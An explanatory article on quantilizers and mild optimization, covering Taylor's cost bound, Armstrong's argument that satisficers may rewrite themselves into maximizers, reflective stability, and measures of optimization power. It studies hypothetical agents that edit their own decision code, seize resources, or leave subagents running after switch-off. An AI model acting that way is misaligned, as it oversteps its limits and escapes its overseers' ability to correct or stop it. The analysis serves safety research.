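# Could a quantilizer build or become a maximizer? The reflective stability of mild optimization

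## What a quantilizer is, and why it matters what it builds

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that picks at random from the higher-scoring part of a trusted range of actions, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, set out the idea in a forum post in September 2015. She followed it with a paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", for a 2016 workshop of the AAAI, an international society for AI research. The quantilizer remains more a tool for thinking about flawed goals than a design ready to build, according to *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the later discussion.

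A quantilizer is designed to limit the damage an AI system does when its designers have specified its goal badly. The limit applies to the quantilizer's own choices. But it may choose to build another agent or change its own code, and the resulting agent might not be under the same limit.

### Maximizers and flawed goals

Much of the theory of idealized agents starts from expected utility. In the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory has three parts: a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is; a probability function, which gives each event a number between 0 and 1; and a rule that the value of an act is its expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and adds up the results:

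EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w), summed over all outcomes w.

A maximizer is an agent that always takes the available option with the highest expected utility. An option with a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of an outcome worth nothing has an expected utility of 9.

A maximizer needs a utility function. The one its designers write down, the proxy utility U, will rarely match their true utility V, which represents what they actually want. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market. If U counts only the profits, the maximizer has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

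Small versions of this problem turned up in machine learning years ago. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collected several. A program that learned to play the boat race CoastRunners kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the course. Simulated walkers evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over. Simulated swimmers got free energy from errors in the software's collision calculations. In each case the score was a fair guide to good performance within the range of behaviour the designers had in mind, but a strong search for high scores tends to end up outside that range, where the score was a poor guide.

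In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives the example of someone asking a powerful AI to paint one car pink. The person wants the AI to paint one car and then stop, but a maximizer that gets utility for every pink car would go on to fill the galaxies with them.

Capping the goal, the obvious fix, helps less than one would expect. Let the utility be 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. The agent is never quite certain that it has succeeded, so it still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of at least one pink car above a plan with a probability of 0.999. As long as using more energy makes success slightly more likely, a maximizer has a reason to use it, until no energy is left.

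Yudkowsky calls the missing property mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to score higher. Mildness concerns how hard an agent pushes on whatever score it has, so it is different from having a low impact on the world. If designers subtracted a penalty for side effects from the utility, a maximizer would work as hard as possible to drive the measured side effects to zero, and a subtle flaw in the measure would come under the same pressure as a flaw in the original goal. An older, related idea is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, but extreme options reach the threshold too.

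### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor's design also needs a base distribution, usually written γ (gamma), which is a probability distribution over actions or plans that the designers assume to be fairly safe. In MIRI's example, γ weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it. Designers might approximate such a distribution by training a generative model on records of people attempting the task.

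We trust the distribution as a whole, not each action in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely fine, even if the person picking can't tell which one is rotten. But someone who searches the heap for the apple that scores highest on a faulty test may end up with the rotten one every time.

A q-quantilizer, where q is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by utility. In practice it would rank all the actions by expected proxy utility, go down the list from the top until the actions it has passed add up to a probability of q under γ, and then draw one of them, keeping their relative weights from γ. Where the cutoff falls in the middle of an action, only the part above the cutoff counts. If Q(a) is the probability that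 the quantilizer takes action a, then:

- for an action above the cutoff, Q(a) = γ(a)/q;
- for the action at the cutoff, Q(a) is whatever probability remains;
- for an action below the cutoff, Q(a) = 0.

Suppose a garage asks an AI system to paint a customer's car pink. The proxy utility of a plan is the probability that the car is pink by evening. The numbers under γ stand for how often human car painters would choose each plan.

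| Plan | Probability under γ | Proxy utility U | Probability for a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take over every garage nearby and paint any car that might be the right one | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 2. Strip, prime, spray three coats, inspect | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 3. Prime and spray two coats | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4. Send the car to a specialist | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5. Spray two coats without primer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
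| 6. Spray one coat | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 7. Wrap the car in pink vinyl | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 8. Use a paint roller | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 9. Use spray cans from a hardware shop | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10. Put the job off until tomorrow | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

A maximizer takes plan 1 because it scores 0.009 higher than plan 2. A 0.1-quantilizer fills its top tenth starting from the best plan. Plans 1 and 2 have a combined probability of 0.05 under γ, which leaves room for half of plan 3's probability and nothing below it. Dividing each plan's share by 0.1 gives the quantilizer's chance of choosing it, shown in the last column. The quantilizer will probably do a careful paint job, but it has a one in ten chance of taking over the garages.

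One in ten is a high rate for a plan like that. It is ten times the rate among the human painters, which is already alarming in this example, and ten times is the maximum possible increase.

The value of q sets how far the agent departs from γ. A 1-quantilizer samples from γ, so it imitates the humans. Carey notes that as q shrinks towards 0, the quantilizer approaches an agent that takes the best action with nonzero probability under γ. In the garage example, this already happens at q = 0.01, because plan 1 fills the top hundredth and the quantilizer is certain to choose it. For values of q in between, MIRI expects behaviour "like a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer".

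### The cost bound

The case for the design rests on a short theorem. Let c be any function that gives each action a cost of zero or more. The cost stands for the harm that U leaves out, and nobody has to know what it is. Then the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from γ. The proof takes two lines:

1. For every action a, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.
2. Therefore Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

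Line 1 follows from the definition, since an action above the cutoff gets probability exactly γ(a)/q, an action at the cutoff gets that much or less, and an action below it gets zero. Line 2 comes from multiplying both sides by each action's cost and summing over all actions. The inequality still holds because no cost is negative.

So the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on γ, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. If human painters cause some disaster once in a million jobs, a 0.1-quantilizer that draws from the same plans causes it at most once in a hundred thousand. A maximizer has no such bound, because it takes the disastrous plan every time if that plan scores highest.

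The converse also holds, which explains why Taylor chose this rule over other ways of mixing imitation with optimization. If an agent gives some action a probability greater than γ(a)/q, and only that action has a cost, then the agent's expected cost exceeds 1/q times that of γ. So an agent that respects the bound for every cost function must give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. An agent gets the most expected proxy utility under that limit by giving the actions with the highest proxy utility their maximum probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

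Arbital describes a looser version of the same idea, as a game against an adversary. The adversary can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as what ordinarily happens stays tolerable. Its best move is to put the harm on an outcome that would ordinarily be very improbable. It can therefore easily target an agent that aims for a single brilliant outcome, but not one that spreads its choice over many good outcomes.

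What the designers care about in the end is V. If U errs only by leaving out costs, so that V = U − c, and if the expected cost under γ is k, then the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q. Carey proves a slightly more general form. The formula shows what is at stake in the choice of q, since a smaller q raises the first term and also raises the possible loss. In the garage, let plan 1 do harm worth five pink cars and let the other plans do none:

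| q | Probability of plan 1 | Expected U | Expected cost | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | −4.00 |

Here a mild quantilizer does better than the human painters, one that optimizes harder does worse than they do, and the one that optimizes hardest is effectively a maximizer. Designers who don't know c can't tell which row is best, so they have to set q from a guess at how safe γ is.

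The bound has limits even before the agent builds anything. It is useful only if the expected harm under γ is small, because it may still allow, say, ten times that harm. MIRI warns of a problem when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The great harms and great benefits may roughly cancel for a human, but a quantilizer can multiply the harms without keeping the benefits. The bound also applies only to a single draw. An agent that quantilizes two decisions separately, with q = 0.125 each time, can make a particular harmful pair of actions 64 times as likely as under γ, whereas one draw over pairs with the same q could make it at most 8 times as likely. It is therefore safer to treat each draw as choosing a whole plan.

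### Building a maximizer, or becoming one

Every plan in the garage was a way of getting paint or vinyl onto a car. People also write and run computer programs to finish tasks, and a capable AI system could do the same. Plan 1 could instead be to write a program that searches for the actions most likely to make the car pink, and let the program carry them out. This plan scores very well on U. If its probability under γ is 0.01, the 0.1-quantilizer draws it one time in ten.

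Once the program runs, the world contains a maximizer with the same flawed goal. It doesn't draw its actions from γ and has no q, so it can take actions that no human painter would consider and that the quantilizer could never have drawn, which makes the pink galaxies possible again.

A quantilizer with access to its own code might also become a maximizer itself, without building a separate one. Its code ranks the options and picks one at random from the top fraction, and a small edit would make it pick the top option instead. Yudkowsky argues more generally that an AI's thinking has many steps at which taking the highest-ranking solution is just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. After the edit, the system would make every decision as a maximizer, with the same hardware and goal as before.

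Building or becoming a maximizer would defeat the purpose of the design, which is to protect against errors in U that the designers failed to notice. A maximizing successor would search out those errors. A successor here means any agent that takes over the work, whether newly built or a rewritten version of the original. Taylor's proof depends on the quantilizer making no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. This bound covers the quantilizer's decision to create a successor, but not the successor's own choices.

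Asking only that the agent not try too hard doesn't help either. Yudkowsky observes that a sufficiently intelligent human might at some point get lazy and build an AI to do the work, because that takes only a bounded amount of effort. A mild agent could reason the same way and produce strong optimization with little effort of its own. Yudkowsky therefore considers the central difficulty of mild optimization to be reflective stability, the question of whether an agent that approves of its own way of deciding would also approve of replacing it with a different one.

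Taylor addressed the worry about delegation by arguing that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand decisions to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under γ. The worry was first raised about satisficers, since a maximizer can be a very effective way for them to reach their threshold.

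## Why satisficers can turn into maximizers

The argument that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer goes back to *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong granted that satisficers look attractive. Suppose an agent's utility U is the number of paperclips it makes, and its threshold is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, it has reached the threshold, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't go on to turn the universe into paperclips or keep recounting the ten to be more certain of them.

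The trouble starts if the agent can change its own code. Armstrong's argument then runs as follows:

1. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected U reaches its threshold.
2. A maximizer of U yields at least as much expected U as a satisficer does.
3. For a self-improving agent, rewriting itself as a maximizer may be simple, while the strategy it would otherwise have to work out and follow may be complicated.
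4. So the easy way to reach the threshold is to become a maximizer and leave the strategy to it.

He concludes that unless designers ban every version of this move, they should assume a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer.

Step 2 states that expected U is at least as high if a maximizer of U exists as if a satisficer of U exists: E(U | a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U | a satisficer of U exists). At every decision the maximizer takes the option with the highest expected U, while the satisficer sometimes takes one with lower expected U. One reader asked for a proof, since a cautious satisficer might pass up a lottery ticket that is worth more than its price on average. Armstrong answered that this caution makes the satisficer worse at maximizing expected U. He allowed one exception, a world in which other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer.

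The inequality is close to true by definition, as long as both agents have the same information and enough computing power to compare their options. Arbital's *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)* points out that a real machine can't calculate the expected utility of every possible action, so a rewritten agent would only approximate a maximizer. This barely weakens the argument, which requires only that the satisficer expects the rewritten agent to reach the threshold.

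The argument depends more on step 3 than on steps 1 and 2, but step 3 has less support. Steps 1 and 2 show that the rewrite is acceptable whenever a maximizer could reach the threshold, but every other plan that reaches the threshold is acceptable too. The rewrite is likely only if something in the agent favours it. Armstrong suggests that the agent would favour it because it is easy, which matters only if the agent tends to find or prefer easy plans.

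An agent that can't change its own code might build a maximizer instead. Tim Tyler's 2009 essay *Stopping Superintelligence* describes a machine that switches itself off when ordered to but leaves behind many helpers and subcontractors still working on its original task. Tyler later suggested, in reply to Armstrong, that what satisficers "want" was beside the point. Building a maximizing helper is often a simple and effective way to satisfice, and the helper may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has stopped. Tyler was fairly optimistic that designers could prevent this, for instance by making the agent count its helpers as part of itself and switch them off too.

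### When the agent is already satisfied

Armstrong argued that becoming a maximizer meets a satisficer's threshold, whereas staying a satisficer might not. He was replying to the objection that a satisficer seems to have no reason to change if it already expects to reach its threshold. If merely staying a satisficer were always enough to meet the threshold, the agent would be content with that and would never get anything done.

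This shows only that the satisfied agent has no reason to refuse the change, not that it has a reason to make it, which is less than the title of the post suggests. Over many decisions, though, that could be enough, because a maximizer of U has nothing to gain from turning back into a satisficer. If the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the rewrite at each decision, the probability that it was still a satisficer after 1,000 decisions would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

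Another reader expected a satisficer to look ahead and protect its position. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 9 can choose either 20 paperclips for certain, or a gamble with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none. A maximizer would probably gamble. Both options put the satisficer's expected utility above the threshold, but only the certain 20 is sure to keep it there. Armstrong answered that a satisficer has no motive to keep satisficing. It only needs an action that reaches the threshold now, and both do. He had tried to design an agent with the extra motive but couldn't get it to work. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can blind itself or switch itself off once it gets there, because it never has to lower its estimate if it learns nothing new.

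A satisficer's threshold separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones but doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. A satisficer therefore nearly always needs a tie-breaking rule, whereas a maximizer needs one only when several options tie for best, which is rare.

Armstrong later saw this as the real problem with satisficers, more than any pull towards maximizing. Imagine an agent with a threshold of 0.5 that can make one paperclip by pressing a button a minute from now. It could wait and press the button, or rewrite itself as a paperclip maximizer, which would also press it. It could even rewrite itself as a maximizer of some unrelated goal, because if a maximizer of that goal wouldn't press the button, a maximizer of the opposite goal generally would. Or it could send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. The threshold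 permits all of these, so designers who want the agent to do the minimum required have to define that minimum and build it in.

The agent's choice may therefore depend entirely on the order in which it considers its options. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing as a safer alternative to maximizing in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and acknowledged this flaw. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) illustrates it with a clever system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success. If the system considers easy strategies first, there is no problem. But the first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which also meets the requirement. Telling the agent to prefer whichever option meets the requirement soonest would break ties, but it would also make the agent a maximizer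 of speed.

### The game show

A satisficer that is still below its threshold does have a reason to do something different. One reader asked why it couldn't then make the same choices as a maximizer without rewriting itself. A commenter called BruceyB replied with an example where it can't, but admitted the example was contrived.

Sally the Satisficer has a threshold of 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that opens with a fair coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns that down, she gets 10. She knows all this in advance and can rewrite herself before the toss.

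Suppose she stays a satisficer and wins the toss. The prize of 9 meets her threshold, so she takes it and never sees the 10. If she has become a maximizer, she turns down the 9 and takes the 10.

| Before the toss, Sally... | Coin lost | Coin won | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays a satisficer | 8 | 9 | ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5 |
| becomes a maximizer | 8 | 10 | ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9 |

She falls short of 9 if she stays as she is and reaches exactly 9 if she rewrites herself, so of the two options, only the rewrite is acceptable by her own rule.

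The example assumes that Sally takes the first offer that is good enough. Holding out for the 10 would also meet her threshold at that point, so a different tie-breaking rule might seem to save her. Let p be the probability that she settles for the 9. Before the toss, her expected number of paperclips is then

½ · 8 + ½ · (9p + 10(1 − p)) = 9 − p/2.

This reaches 9 only if p is zero. If there is any chance that she will settle for the 9, she is below her threshold before the toss and has a reason to change.

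However, she could also get to 9 without becoming a maximizer, either by raising her threshold to 10 or by adding a single rule against accepting the first prize. So the example proves that a satisficer can have a positive reason to rewrite itself, but not that the result will be a maximizer. To show that, Armstrong still needs the premise that becoming a maximizer is the easy change to make.

Another commenter complained that the example blurs two kinds of agent. The first is a maximizer whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips. The commenter is right that if Sally were this kind, the rewrite would gain her nothing, because 10 paperclips would be worth no more to her than 9 and both rows of the table would come to 8.5. The second kind is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. The commenter argued that a Sally of this kind would see before the toss that the game is worth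 9 to her, and so would not rewrite herself. But the game is worth 9 to her only if she will refuse the first prize, and she knows that she won't.

### Choosing a whole strategy in advance

Sally runs into trouble because she decides in stages. Before the toss, she applies her threshold to the whole game. After she wins the toss, she applies the same threshold to the rest of the game, where 9 paperclips are enough.

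If she chose a complete strategy at the start and then followed it, the difficulty would disappear. Of her two strategies, taking the first prize if she wins the toss has an expected value of 8.5, and refusing it and taking the second has an expected value of 9. Only the latter meets her threshold, so she adopts it. When the host offers her the 9, she refuses it, as her strategy requires, without having changed her code.

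Updateless decision theory describes agents that work this way, doing what they would have wanted to commit themselves to before they learned what situation they were in. Armstrong added the example to his post, but concluded that a satisficer with this remedy would already behave as a maximizer in many situations. If it had limited computing power and wasn't sure of finding all the right strategies in advance, it might also rewrite itself as a maximizer as a precaution.

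In Sally's case the two kinds of agent behave the same way because her threshold happens to equal the game's maximum payoff. With a threshold of 8.5, both strategies would pass. Her original tie-breaking rule would then choose between them, as one commenter noted, and she might well settle for the 9.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that a maximizer choosing a whole strategy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair, meaning that results depend on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. A world that punishes maximizers for being maximizers, Armstrong's exception, would not be fair. The proof pairs any strategy that involves self-modification with one that looks the same from outside but involves none. If the original strategy has a robot rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the paired strategy has the robot make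 the same movements without changing its circuits, then act as the rewired robot would have acted. In a fair world, the two strategies therefore have equal expected utility.

The same pairing works for a satisficer. If a strategy that includes a rewrite reaches the threshold, so does its partner without the rewrite, and the agent never needs to rewrite itself. But the agent may still choose the rewrite, since both strategies pass. And the partner of "become a maximizer" is to behave exactly as the maximizer would have, which is just as dangerous.

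Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem because no powerful agent could settle its response to every possible situation in a single computation. Realistic agents have to do new thinking when a situation arises. For an agent that chooses its responses one at a time, the result requires a further assumption that its choices don't interfere with each other. Without it, even a maximizer can have a reason to rewrite itself. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice will probably be red, then red is the better choice now, and it ends up with $5 instead of $10.

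### Moving the threshold into the utility function

One of Armstrong's critics thought the whole argument depended on a badly described agent. A utility function is supposed to cover everything an agent prefers, including any preference for stopping. Armstrong had given his satisficer a maximizer's utility function and added a separate stopping rule, so the agent would drop the rule when it could. The critic compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and is bound by the law but can suspend it whenever he likes.

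The critic proposed building the threshold into the agent's utility function instead. In one version, utility rises with the expected number of paperclips until it reaches 9, then stays at 9. This agent is indifferent about becoming a paperclip maximizer. In another version, utility is 1 when the expected number is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would refuse to become a paperclip maximizer, because that would push the expected number above 11.

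Armstrong replied that the critic's satisficers are already maximizers with bounded utility functions, while satisficers as he defines them tend to become maximizers. The remaining disagreement was only about what the word "satisficer" means, and the critic agreed.

The two definitions still differ in practice when the agent faces a long shot. A gamble with a 10^−100 probability of producing 10^101 paperclips has an expected yield of 10, so Armstrong's satisficer accepts the gamble, although it will almost certainly get nothing. If the cap applies to each outcome before the agent averages, the same gamble is worth 9 × 10^−100, practically zero, and the agent would much rather make 9 paperclips. This agent also has a reason not to let an uncapped maximizer replace it, since the replacement would take the gamble.

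So an agent with the cap inside its utility function tends to keep its goal. More generally, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means that the agent goes on serving its present goal, however badly its designers chose it. An agent that maximizes a capped utility isn't mild, though, as the pink car showed, so the critic's repair keeps the goal but gives up the mildness that made satisficing attractive. One proposed remedy caps both the utility and the expected utility.

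A satisficer with several goals can also turn into a maximizer. One reader observed that maximizing one thing can ruin the chances of getting enough of another, so an agent that needs an expected U₁ above N₁ and an expected U₂ above N₂ would reject a maximizer of U₁ alone. Armstrong replied by combining the goals into U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂) and requiring an expected U₃ above 0. This test is somewhat stricter than the two separate ones, but any successor that passes it meets both targets, so a maximizer of U₃ can still be acceptable. The reader still hoped that a satisficer with hundreds of goals, covering much of what people care about, would find it hard to neglect the rest.

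### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Yudkowsky's Arbital pages use two terms to describe the problem with satisficers. Both concern which successors an agent would approve, and both are defined relative to some feature of the agent, such as its goal or its way of deciding.

- An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it can approve a successor that is like itself in that respect.
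- An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it approves only successors that are like itself in that respect.

Arbital's *Reflective stability* also describes stability from the agent's point of view. Given how a stable agent thinks now, it finds any other way of thinking unacceptable. Some definitions are narrower.

A satisficer with threshold θ approves any successor whose expected utility it estimates to be at least θ. Satisficing is reflectively consistent because another satisficer with the same threshold can qualify, but it isn't reflectively stable because a maximizer of the same utility function can qualify too. This consistency isn't guaranteed in every situation. In Sally's case, a satisficer that keeps her threshold of 9 has an expected utility below 9, so she can't approve of staying as she is.

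An agent may be reflectively stable in some respects but not others. A maximizer that cares only about paperclips will build only other paperclip maximizers, so its goal is reflectively stable. A satisficer's goal may not be. In Armstrong's button example, the satisficer could accept a successor with a different goal, as long as the successor pressed the button.

Stability also doesn't guarantee safety. People would be better off if a paperclip maximizer were less stable. Designers want an agent that is stable in the features that make it safe. According to Arbital, if satisficing can disappear at the first rewrite, nobody can rely on an analysis that assumed it. The same problem can arise without a full rewrite if the agent creates a component that doesn't satisfice, either inside itself or in the world.

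A meliorizer is an agent that replaces its current policy only with one of higher expected utility. It avoids one weakness of the satisficer, because it never accepts a change merely for being good enough. It can approve a successor that is also a meliorizer, which makes it reflectively consistent. But becoming a maximizer might have higher expected utility than remaining a meliorizer, in which case the agent would approve that change too. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that meliorizers are reflectively stable.

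A satisficer can stay as it is, but a meliorizer that recognizes becoming a maximizer as an improvement has a positive reason to do it. It lacks this reason only if its current policy is already as good as anything a maximizer would achieve. If Sally were a meliorizer whose policy was to refuse the first prize, she would stay as she was, because becoming a maximizer would leave her expected 9 paperclips unchanged. In settings more complicated than Sally's game show, an agent's policy will seldom be that good.

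### The other-izer problem

Yudkowsky's "other-izer" problem is to find a better decision rule, other than maximizing, satisficing or meliorizing. An agent with limited computing power should be able to follow the rule, and people should be comfortable giving it to an AI system built for limited tasks. The rule should be at least reflectively consistent and preferably reflectively stable.

Maximizing fails the requirement about computing power, since no real agent can evaluate all its options. Satisficing is easier to carry out but can be wasteful even when the agent never rewrites itself. Arbital gives an example with a threshold of 0.95 and a policy X whose expected utility is 0.98. The agent could just as well choose randomly between X and a policy Y that is worth nothing, and the mixture would still meet the threshold if the probability of X were at least 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969. So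 the agent might accept a 3% chance of complete failure for no reason.

LessWrong's entry on satisficers still describes the problem as open. Projects such as SatisfIA continue to work on alternatives. *Aspiration-Based Designs: Informal Introduction* (2024) describes SatisfIA as research on agents that meet goals stated as constraints and don't maximize anything.

For mild optimization, Yudkowsky adds on Arbital that the new rule should have a setting for how hard the agent optimizes. This setting should be stable too, so that a mild agent doesn't approve a successor that optimizes harder. In a quantilizer, the setting would be q.

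## What counts as building or becoming a strong optimizer

A strong optimizer is a system that optimizes for a score without the limit that the original agent was under. Let M be the set of plans in a quantilizer's base distribution that would create a strong optimizer or turn the agent into one. How easily the quantilizer could lose its mildness depends on how many plans are in M.

The limit on a quantilizer's chance of drawing a plan from M depends heavily on which plans M includes. A 0.1-quantilizer makes each plan at most ten times as likely as it is under γ, so its chance of drawing a plan from M is at most ten times M's total probability under γ. Suppose again that plan 1 in the garage is to write a search program. If M contains only this plan, M has a probability of 0.01 under γ, and the quantilizer's chance of drawing from it is at most 0.1. But plan 4 is to send the car to a specialist,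 a business that pursues profit and has no q. If M includes plan 4 too, its probability under γ is 0.11 and the limit is 1.1, which rules nothing out.

### Becoming and building

A mild agent becomes a strong optimizer by changing how it makes decisions, and builds one by setting up a separate system that makes decisions. The mild agent no longer exists after becoming a strong optimizer, but after building one it remains and may behave as mildly as before, which makes the strong optimizer harder to notice and stop.

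One example is a helper that keeps working after its maker is satisfied. Tyler called this a "resource-gathering minion" in the replies to *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose the garage's AI system sets up a purchasing program so that it never runs out of pink paint. The car is pink on Tuesday and the system stops work, but the program is still buying paint on Friday because its instructions don't depend on the car. Armstrong concluded in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that switching off the original AI then achieves little, and that people have to control or shut down its subagents.

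Tyler's essay gives two reasons why an agent might want helpers even if it could do the work alone. Helpers multiply what it can do, and they spread it out so that it can survive an attack on its centre of operations. Designers also face a dilemma over how far ahead the agent should look. If it cares what happens after its switch-off date, it has a reason to leave helpers behind. If it doesn't, it can push problems such as waste past that date.

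Tyler's proposal to count helpers as part of the agent blurs the line between building and becoming, since an agent that adds a helper also changes itself. M includes both kinds of plan, so nobody has to decide exactly where the agent ends. The difference still matters for safeguards, because an agent that can't edit its own code may still build a maximizer.

### From a thermostat to a deleted line of code

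The definition of M is clear for a program that searches the whole world for ways to make a car pink, but less clear for weaker, more ordinary devices.

Installing a thermostat forces part of the world to have a particular temperature. On Arbital, Yudkowsky worries that if this doesn't count as added optimization pressure, an agent could add a lot of optimization without building a full subagent or rewriting itself. But if it does count, M includes every plan with a heated drying room, so pushing toward a target can't be enough for membership in M.

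**Running a solver on a sub-problem.** The agent needs to collect paint from five shops and runs a program that finds the shortest route. The program is a maximizer within that task, but it can only choose among routes. A program with the same structure would be far more worrying if it chose among messages to the customer and scored them by the chance that the customer accepts any pink car.

**Keeping the best of 10,000 candidates.** The agent draws 10,000 plans from γ and takes the one with the highest U. This step maximizes U over the candidates, but a plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most 10,000 times its probability under γ. This is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 0.0001. A 0.1-quantilizer has a cap of ten, so this step loosens its cap a thousandfold, whereas keeping the best of ten candidates wouldn't loosen it at all. Whether a plan belongs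 to M therefore depends on the q of the agent that carries it out.

An agent told to make money could hire a professional trader. This creates no new optimizer, because the trader already existed and was already seeking profit. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that smart engineers designed. If M covers only newly created optimizers, an agent with money can get around it by hiring existing ones.

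**Training a model on the metric.** The agent trains a neural network until it scores well on U. The training optimizes strongly for U, but the resulting network may or may not pursue U itself. Yudkowsky uses the word "daemons" for optimizers that arise as a by-product inside a system or its surroundings, and wants their optimizing power to count against the agent even if creating them took the agent little effort. An agent could therefore carry out a plan in M without knowing it.

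Launching a successor looks like the central case of building a strong optimizer, but whether it counts depends on how mild the successor is. Yudkowsky allows that a plan to build an AI exactly as mild as its maker could count as mild.

A quantilizer that deletes its own random step makes only a small edit and launches no new system, but this is the clearest example of becoming a maximizer. We therefore can't judge whether a change belongs in M by its size.

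Several of these can appear in one innocent plan. In a careful paint job, an agent might choose the cheapest supplier, the shortest route and the drying temperature that tested best, taking the highest-ranking option each time. MIRI points out that there is no indivisible act of thinking, so an agent has to break its problems into sub-computations, and adversaries can then arise inside the agent as well as outside it. Yudkowsky's observation that a maximizing step can slip in almost anywhere applies to these inner steps and to whatever the agent sets up in the world.

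He says we could be sure that a satisficer stays mild only if it did all its thinking locally, using fixed and known algorithms that satisfice and definitely don't maximize. It also couldn't set up any computation in its surroundings, or include any conditional step in its policy, that was more complicated than a pocket calculator. Few useful systems would meet these conditions, so M can't be the set of all plans that contain a maximizing step. That set would include nearly everything a capable agent does.

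### Counting bits of optimization

One way to separate the thermostat from the successor is to measure how much each one optimizes. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a measure based on how unlikely the result would have been without any optimization. It requires a ranking of outcomes from worse to better and a baseline probability distribution over them. The optimization power behind an outcome x, in bits, is

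−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, under the baseline).

Each extra bit means the baseline would do this well half as often. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes, which takes −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Yudkowsky notes that the same method can rate a plan by how rarely a random plan would have expected utility at least as high.

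For a quantilizer, the obvious baseline is γ. In the garage, γ does at least as well as the careful three-coat job 5% of the time, so that job scores 4.3 bits. Writing the search program is the top plan and has a probability of 0.01, so it scores 6.6 bits. That is only 2.3 bits more than a good paint job, for a plan that releases a maximizer into the world. A plan with a probability of 0.01 under γ can never score more than 6.6 bits, whatever its effects.

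A baseline with no optimization has the opposite fault. Paint almost never lands on a car in three even coats by chance, so every plan in the garage would get a very high score. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem", since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley but hard to get in a desert.

The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the measure gives the first far more bits. This is odd for a measure of effort, but a button that launches a maximizer should count heavily in M, however easy it is to press. Yudkowsky's own example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimizing once, while the machine had to optimize afresh in every game, so a measure of the programmers' effort would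 miss everything the machine did afterwards.

A bit count based on a ranking of outcomes also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a version that accounts for the size of these differences, but its results depend on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome can never happen. The post leaves finding a better measure as an open problem.

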